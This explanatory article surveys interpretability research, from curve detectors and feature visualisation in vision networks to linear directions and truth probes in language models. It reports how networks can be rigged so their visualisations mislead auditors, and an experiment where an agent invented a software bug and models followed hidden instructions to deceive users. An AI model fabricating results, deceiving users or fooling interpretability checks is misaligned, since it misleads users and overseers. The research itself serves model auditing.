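When an early and a full curve detector have slightly different angles, the curve-shaped weights between them are often stronger on the side of the curve that fits the early detector better. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the angle of the full detector. Early detectors respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but full detectors do not, which is consistent with their negative weights from early detectors at opposite angles. Olah and colleagues found nothing in the weights to suggest a second major cause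 of activation. This is useful evidence of purity because it doesn't depend on choosing the right test images, though they cannot explain many small weights.

The neurons that receive input from the curve detectors mostly detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved shapes, as one would expect if those detectors do detect curves. If they also had an important second use, some of their strongest connections should lead to neurons unrelated to curves. The distinction between a shape and an object is less clear in the next layer, mixed4a. One neuron there looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds, oddly, at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the researchers prefer to call it a tilted-circle detector.

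For the final argument, the researchers tried to build the detectors by hand. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of a blank network, recreating hundreds of neurons over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that this network and InceptionV1 had similar activations when shown the same drawn curves across a range of radii and angles. The researchers' account of the weights was therefore detailed enough to produce a working detector, which rules out the possibility that it was merely a plausible story. But testing with drawn curves cannot reveal rare responses to other things, and Olah and colleagues say their seven arguments do not fully exclude such responses.

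None of these arguments involves removing the curve detectors and measuring the effect on the network's classifications. The causal claims here are about what activates the neuron, not what the neuron does to the output. Olah reports a removal experiment on the dog-head circuit, in which the network misclassified animals that faced right when the detector for a right-facing head and neck was removed.

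### How feature visualisation works

Several of these arguments, and much of the inventory of InceptionV1, rely on feature visualisation. The method starts with an image of random noise and keeps the network's weights fixed. It then calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation of the chosen neuron, and changes every pixel in the direction that increases it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes each step as

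x ← x + η ∂f/∂x,

where x is the image, f is the neuron's activation and η is the size of the step. Take an image with two pixels and a neuron with activation 2x₁ − x₂. The derivatives are 2 and −1, so a step of size 0.1 changes the image (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.4) and raises the activation from 0.5 to 1.0. In a real network the derivatives change as the image changes, and the process may stop at an image that is only better than its close neighbours.

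An image optimised to activate a neuron tends to look like noise unless the optimisation is constrained. Practitioners therefore shift and rotate the image during optimisation, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes remain, or they adjust the image's wave-like components instead of separate pixels. These choices make the images easier to recognise, but the images then reflect the method as well as the neuron.

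### Visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. In one example, they built a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a donut under feature visualisation. They combined an existing feather neuron F, an existing donut neuron D and a classifier E, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by optimisation. If k is a large number, the new neuron in effect computes

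ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)).

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and the neuron copies F. During visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and the optimisation increases D. Geirhos and colleagues applied this trick to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With another trick, they made the visualisations of all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical, without changing the network's accuracy. The second trick works because optimised images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph does.

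A second experiment is more relevant, because nobody had tampered with InceptionV1 when the OpenAI researchers studied it. Geirhos and colleagues visualised the neurons for InceptionV1's output classes, then compared how these pictures and photographs activated each layer. They scored the similarity between a picture and photographs of the same class on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The pictures of cats, for example, activated the final cat neuron largely through different earlier neurons than photographs of cats did. The experiment did not test pictures of neurons in the middle of the network, such as the curve detectors, which have a much shorter path from the pixels.

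Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which images most and least activate a neuron does not guarantee good predictions of its response to other images. For example, one neuron might output the brightness of a single pixel, from 0 to 1, while another outputs 0 up to a brightness of 0.9 and then rises steeply to 1. Both have their lowest output at 0 and their highest at 1, so their visualisations are the same, but at a brightness of 0.8 the first outputs 0.8 and the second outputs 0. The proof does not show how common such cases are, but it is a good reason to test neurons on intermediate inputs, as the OpenAI researchers did with drawn curves and with photographs from every band of activation. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network and other methods to confirm what it suggests.

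Newer methods try to keep the images realistic. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects photographs or patches of photographs that activate the neuron, then optimises an image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of the photographs, rather than maximising the neuron's activation. It gives more weight to activations that matter to the neuron, so that grass in the background of bird photographs does not end up in the picture for a beak detector. People in the user study found the pictures easier to understand than those from earlier methods. However, because the method starts from photographs already selected for the neuron, its pictures provide less independent evidence of what the neuron detects.

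*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reviews other recent methods, which search for prompts that make an image generator produce images that strongly activate a feature. This avoids many unnatural images, but it can be hard to tell which parts of an image come from the generator.

Conventional visualisation can still give correct answers when researchers know what to expect. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied it to a model that predicts human brain activity. The images for successive areas of the visual cortex grew larger in scale and more complex, as expected from neuroscience. But for an area that responds to faces, the model predicted a response to the generated image about four times as strong as its response to a photograph of a face. The method had found the right kind of pattern,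 but in a far more extreme form than the brain normally receives.

### Do the images help people predict activations?

Even an imperfect visualisation might teach people something about a neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, which reports two experiments with 10 and 23 participants. In the first, participants saw images that activated a channel very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 82% of the time with images from feature visualisation and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In the second experiment, people with experience of convolutional networks did no better than those without.

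So the visualisations did help, but less than photographs from the dataset. The task was also as easy as possible, since the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of activation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested harder versions of the task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a study of 767 units in nine networks with more than 130,000 responses. For two of the networks, they chose new photographs with slightly less extreme activations, around the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply for people who had seen photographs, and almost to chance for those who had seen visualisations. People could often recognise what activates a neuron most but could not predict its behaviour more generally.

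On the easy version, none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, although some had over ten times as many parameters or had been trained on 400 million images. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that making networks larger or more accurate does not make their individual neurons easier to understand.

Later work found that participants can sometimes answer correctly by rejecting the photograph that resembles the weakly activating images, without understanding what the neuron detects. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking. These should have told participants almost nothing, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The original study had scored these networks at 83% and 80%, so the transformer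 scores higher once each network's baseline is subtracted.

This makes the rankings of the nine networks doubtful, but photographs probably do help more than visualisations. Borowski and colleagues had also tried showing a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, which removes the shortcut. Accuracy in that test was 73% with a photograph and 65% with a visualisation.

Colin and colleagues then designed tests without the shortcut and applied them to latents from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers. Participants saw a visualisation, nine photographs and maps of where each photograph activated the latent. They then either clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph or described what it represents. The median score for clicking, on a scale where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100, was 86 for a transformer trained on labeled images.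 Four newer models of the same size class, trained on captions or unlabeled images, scored between 71 and 79.7. The models' performance on other tasks did not predict these scores, which supports the earlier conclusion that more capable models are not automatically easier to interpret.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a latent. They were most confident when describing latents from DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between people's descriptions.

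## Which interpretable directions have been found in language models?

The first well-known directions in language models came from word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. Researchers later looked in the residual stream of transformers, where a word's vector also reflects the text before it, and found directions for sentiment, place, time, the state of a board game and a chatbot's character traits. In most cases they had to choose the concept first, and that choice can determine whether the search succeeds.

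### Word vectors

An analogy test asks for a missing word, as in "man is to woman as king is to what?". The standard method computes

x = v(king) − v(man) + v(woman),

where v gives a word's vector. It then returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to x, meaning the highest dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that the closest word is "queen", so the steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are roughly the same.

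The usual test excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, which makes it easier than it looks. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) reports that without this rule, the closest word tends to be one of those three, most often the starting word (here, "king"). The steps differ too much between word pairs for the arithmetic to work as claimed. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) points out that for "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?", the nearest neighbour of "scream" may be "screaming", so the method can give the right answer even if the two steps are unrelated.

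GloVe's drop from 75% on one analogy test to under 30% on the larger BATS test was an early warning that a high score can depend on which relations are tested. BATS covers 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, so a few favourable relations are not enough for a high score. But a low score does not prove that the information is missing. *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, a reference page from the Association for Computational Linguistics, reports that methods that learn a relation from a whole set of word pairs do considerably better than those that rely on a single pair. The main methods for finding directions in transformers also learn from many examples.

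### Difference of means and linear probes

Both methods start with two sets of texts, P with the property and N without it, and record the model's activation h for each text. The difference-of-means direction is

v = (average of h over P) − (average of h over N),

scaled to length one. A linear probe instead learns weights w and an offset c that predict the label:

probability of the property = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c))).

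Training adjusts w and c until the probabilities are high for texts in P and low for texts in N. The direction is w, scaled to length one.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the texts are four film reviews. The second neuron responds to long reviews, and length also raises the first neuron's activation. The average activations are (3, 1) for the positive reviews and (1, 1) for the negative ones. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes the direction (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A probe can use the weights (3, −3) and the offset −3.

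| Review | Activation | Reading along (1, 0) | Probe's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, long | (4, 2) | 4 | 0.95 |
| Positive, short | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.95 |
| Negative, long | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.05 |
| Negative, short | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.05 |

The short positive review and the long negative one have the same value along the difference-of-means direction. The probe distinguishes them because its negative weight on the second neuron subtracts the effect of length. However, the difference of means is better for changing the activations. Adding (2, 0) to the two negative reviews gives (4, 2) and (2, 0), the activations of the positive ones. A step of the same length along the probe's direction gives (3.4, 0.6) and (1.4, −1.4), which match neither positive review. Reading "cat" and writing "cat" differ in the same way in a layer that also stores "happy".

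In real models, the difference-of-means and probe directions can agree closely. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) compared five methods for finding a sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The difference-of-means and probe directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, while none of the five directions had a similarity above 0.02 with a random direction.

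### Sentiment

The earliest striking result for sentiment involved a single neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, a type of language model that predates the transformer, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network learned only to predict the next byte of text, usually one character. The researchers then trained a probe on its 4,096 units to classify reviews, with a penalty that pushed most of the probe's weights to zero, and one unit stood out as a predictor of sentiment.

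A threshold on that unit correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. A probe on all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, so the other units added very little. The researchers then fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews, which made the reviews mostly positive or mostly negative, respectively. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, such as "Great little item". The network was trained only on product reviews, which may be why one unit tracked sentiment so closely.

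Transformers trained on general text also have a sentiment direction, but it does not line up with a single axis of the residual stream. Tigges and colleagues found it using short templates about films, in which the adjectives and verbs were either all positive or all negative. As few as 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives were enough to find it. In GPT-2 small, they took the tokens from ordinary web text with the most extreme 0.1% of values along this direction and asked GPT-4 to classify their sentiment. GPT-4's labels matched the direction 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the method used to find it. Tokens in the middle of the range were mostly neutral words.

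The reading along this direction also depends on context. In "You never fail", the reading at "fail" starts out negative and becomes positive in later layers, after the model has processed "never". Across 27 such examples, the reading at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of cases.

To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues paired real reviews of opposite sentiment from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and ran them through a larger model, Pythia-1.4b. In one review of each pair, they replaced only the activations' component along the direction with that of the other review. This reversed the model's classification in 17.4% of cases with the difference-of-means direction, 53.5% with a direction trained specifically to have a large effect on the output, and 0.6% with a random direction. Both non-random directions came from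 the film templates, so directions that look very similar on one dataset can have very different effects on another.

Ablating the sentiment direction throughout the text removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews. Ablating it only at commas removed 36%. The model apparently gathers the sentiment of a clause at its punctuation, so a study of emotional words alone would miss much of the signal.

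The more recent paper *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that one direction is only part of how a model represents sentiment. Du, Shi and colleagues wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events in four tones, such as formal and casual, and for four audiences, such as specialists and children. In versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, they subtracted the activation for each negative text from that for its positive counterpart. They averaged these differences to get a shared sentiment direction, which closely matched the average differences for held-out events (median cosine similarity 0.95 to 0.98).

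For an individual pair of texts, though, that direction typically captured only 17% to 30% of the difference's squared length. If it captures 19%, removing it leaves √0.81, or 90%, of the length. The averages can still agree almost perfectly because averaging cancels whatever is specific to one pair. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions would capture far less than 1%, so the shared direction is real. The remainder reflected tone and audience, not just noise. Steering Llama along the tone components produced text that was judged closer to the target tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons and kept the requested sentiment in 98.7% of cases.

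### Place and time

Sentiment has two poles, but a direction can also track a quantity. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people, works of art and news headlines through the Llama-2 models and saved the residual stream at each name's last token. They then trained probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. For numbers, a linear probe chooses the weights w that minimise

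sum of (y − w · h)² + λ‖w‖²,

where y is the true value and λ sets a penalty on large weights, so that the probe relies less on accidents of the training data.

The results below are for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. R² is the share of the variation across unseen names that the probe predicts, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The non-linear probe is a small network with 256 hidden neurons.

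| Names | Number | Predicted value | R², linear probe | R², non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
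| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The non-linear probes were hardly more accurate than the linear ones, which suggests that linear directions capture most of the information about place and time in these activations. Accuracy improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the location made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy considerably. For headlines, probing the full stop after the text worked better than probing the last word. This is similar to the film reviews, where commas carried information about sentiment.

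A probe could score well even if the model has no map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might only have a separate direction for each country. The probe could then learn each country's latitude itself and add up the directions, weighted by those latitudes, which would place every town at the centre of its country.

To test this, they trained probes with one whole country left out and measured the share of other places that were closer to the true location than the prediction was. This error averages 0.5 for random guesses. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from the probe's training data. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others but at the wrong distance. For historical figures, leaving out a century barely changed the error (0.115 and 0.119). The researchers call this weak evidence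 that the model itself represents position, since it might instead have directions for regions that do not follow national borders. They also found individual neurons that track place or time, and intervened on them in simple ways to check that the model relies on them. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same names to fit curves instead of straight lines.

### The Othello board

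Research on Othello shows that a search for features can fail because researchers look for the wrong one. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed the squares played in each game, such as A4 and H6, but didn't include the board or the rules. The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

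The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% to 29% they misclassified in a network with random weights. Non-linear probes misclassified as few as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same model and changed only the labels, from black and white to "mine" and "yours", where "mine" is the colour of the player whose turn it is. The table below shows the percentage of squares that the probes classified correctly, with the first column measured before the first layer.

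| Probe | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 4 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between "mine/yours" and "black/white" labels, but a linear probe cannot. Suppose a square's reading is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then reads 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. Over a whole game, the average reading is about zero for both colours, so no single threshold separates them. A non-linear probe can detect whose turn it is and reverse the sign on white's turns.

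The 75% figure fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data, and empty squares are easy to detect, since a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A probe that recognised all the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be right on about 76% of squares (53% plus half of 47%).

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the directions. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which used the non-linear probe to alter the activations step by step. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

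A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%. However, the board does not fully explain the model's play. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because nearly every empty square is legal by then and a simpler rule is enough.

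A linear probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong feature. The same model has a clear direction for whose disc is on a square but none for the disc's colour, which is how people would normally describe the board. Other features may have no linear direction under any description. Lee and colleagues list work that found linear directions for relations between words that often appear together, such as countries and capitals, but none for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Researchers have also found features that form a circle, such as days of the week.

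### The Jacobian lens

The latents of a sparse autoencoder, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, need to be labeled. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which produces directions that are already labeled. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) derives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, based on how activations affect the model's later output.

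The method measures how a small change to the residual stream, at one layer and one position in a text, would pass through the remaining layers and affect the final layer's residual stream at that position and later ones. For small changes, the effect is proportional to the change, and a table of numbers called the Jacobian gives the proportions. The researchers calculate this table directly from the network's derivatives.

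They then average these tables over positions and over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(final, later position) / ∂h(chosen layer, position).

For a single text, the table combines a concept's general tendency to produce a word with how the model uses that concept in the text. Averaging across texts keeps mostly the general tendency.

The last step uses the model's output weights, which contain a vector u for each token. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of u with the final residual stream, after a rescaling step. Multiplying u by J gives a direction in the earlier layer. Suppose the layer has two dimensions, u for "orange" is (1, 0), and the first row of J is (0.5, 1). The direction for "orange" is then (0.5, 1). If the layer's state is (0, 2), the reading for "orange" is 0 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2. An older method, the logit lens, applies u directly to the earlier layer. In this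 example it would give 0 and fail to detect the word.

To read an activation, the researchers rank all tokens by their scores. They mostly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first across a range of layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

### What happens when researchers swap these directions

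Gurnee and colleagues tested the directions by exchanging one concept for another. If an activation contains an amount a of the vector for "spider" and an amount b of the vector for "ant", they add

(a − b) × (v(ant) − v(spider)),

which swaps the two amounts and leaves everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" normally leads to "8". After the swap, the model's top answer was "6". In 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step, swaps with a random alternative from the same category produced the matching answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

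Swapping the directions for intermediate concepts, such as "spider", took effect earlier in the model than swapping the directions for answers, such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model first identifies the intermediate concept and then uses it to find the answer. If the "spider" direction worked only because it contained some of the "8" direction, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

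A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", also changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, however, swaps produced the intended answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures involved concepts whose directions were only weakly active before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the directions for number tokens do not match how the model represents small numbers.

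In another experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and similar texts, and swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. When asked what language a Spanish passage was in, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was active in all these tasks but affected only some of them.

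The researchers also compared the lens with directions found by averaging. They split each difference-of-means direction for an unstated intermediate concept into a part made of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens readings for the concept fixed. Most of a direction found by averaging may therefore have little influence on the behaviour being studied.

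Ablating the ten most active lens directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice answering. Ablation hurt performance on mathematics problems less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the information the directions would otherwise have carried.

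The lens has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem. The readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, and some in later layers make no sense either. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an invited commentary, calls the lens an imperfect approximation but expects that it could become a standard tool for auditing models with some development. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the method did not replicate on that model. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than the large production models that Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied, and they left open whether small models have the same structure.

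### Character traits and emotions

Researchers have also looked for directions that correspond to how a chatbot behaves. Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, come from applying the difference of means to a model's own answers. The model answers questions once under instructions to show a trait, such as flattering the user, and once under instructions to avoid it. The vector for that trait is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases.

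Du and colleagues cite this work as an example of using directions to control shifts in personality, along with two 2026 studies on emotions. One of these studied valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Lee and colleagues' survey lists further reports of linear directions for flattery, pessimism, refusal and hallucination in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B, and for liberal and conservative perspectives in three other models. It also lists directions for truthfulness.

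The Jacobian lens can help researchers check what such a direction contains. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) breaks directions down into a small set of lens vectors and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This shows which words a direction makes more or less likely, regardless of how researchers labeled it.

Some of the evidence on character traits comes from the lens. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after assistant training. After training, words for reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the user's message. In tests of the model's behavior, words such as "panic" and "manipulation" sometimes appeared in the lens even when the output contained nothing similar.

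They also trained Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Lens directions for words such as "honestly", "ethical" and "truth" were more active after training. Ablating 176 such directions raised the trained model's score to 0.22, reversing most of the improvement, but left the original model's score at 0.25. On a second test, which measured whether the model followed hidden instructions to deceive a user, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Ablation raised it to 0.23, reversing just over half of the improvement.

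## Does a direction found on one dataset hold on another?

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. A high score on this test doesn't show whether the probe detects the property itself or something correlated with it, or whether the model uses the information. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The reversed predictions are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest based on them.

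Much of the evidence on transfer between datasets comes from directions meant to separate true statements from false ones. If such a direction were reliable, it could help detect when a model's output contradicts what the model internally represents as true.

### A probe that detects the wrong thing

Suppose a layer's activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second, association, is 2 if the statement names a city and its own country, and −2 if it names a city and another country. In statements without "not", truth and association always agree. The difference of means over the first two statements below is (2, 4), so the direction is proportional to (1, 2) and depends mostly on association.

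| Statement | True? | Activation | Reading with weights (1, 2) | Reading with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The weights (1, 2) classify the first two statements correctly but misclassify both negated statements. Over all four statements, association is no longer correlated with truth, so the difference of means is (2, 0). The resulting weights, (1, 0), classify all four correctly.

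### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could recognise the word and recall its usual tag. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

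| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large non-linear one can memorise nearly any set of tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%, against 96.6% on the second) but more selective on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

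*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but criticises the control task as a choice of baseline. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag, so the task may have little in common with tagging real text.

These control tasks also do not detect confounds. In the Paris example, the association is present in the activations, so a probe can read it without memorising anything. A researcher has to suspect a particular confound and design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning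 helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers trained probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position.

All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that ranks every negative example above every positive one gives 0.

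### Early truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested a type of truth probe that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced in 2023. Each probe was a small non-linear network, so it did not correspond to a single direction. Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes on activations from a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model for statements about subjects such as animals, companies and inventions. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, a subject missing from their training data. But on negated versions of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was only 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

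The probes had apparently learned a property that correlates with truth only in sentences without "not". Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit the training data equally well, such as being true and commonly believed, or being accepted by scientists. More training data can rule out some of these, but researchers can only use statements they can label with confidence, and most such statements are also widely believed.

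Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs of opposite statements and trains a probe to give them probabilities that add up to one. For a statement x, it minimises

(1 − p(x) − p(not x))² + (the smaller of p(x) and p(not x))².

The second term of the loss stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

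However, any property that one statement in each pair has and the other lacks can satisfy this formula. A probe that outputs 1 for sentences without "not" and 0 for sentences with it has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations of each group separately, but the rescaling did not prevent it when Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple sentences and their negations. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for those with one. The loss was close to zero in all three layers they tested, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%.

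Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed further settings in which unsupervised methods found a prominent feature instead of the model's knowledge. They expected future methods to have the same difficulty, for example in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know.

### Truth directions in Llama 2

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simpler data. Most of its datasets had a single template and topic: cities and countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, or comparisons of numbers between 51 and 99. Other datasets negated these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or". The paper studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

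To choose which activations to probe, they gave the model a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same statement about Toronto. They measured how far each replacement moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was at the end of the statement, including the full stop, and they trained their probes there using difference of means, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search.

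In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words with every method the researchers used. The two datasets have almost nothing in common, so word overlap can't explain this result.

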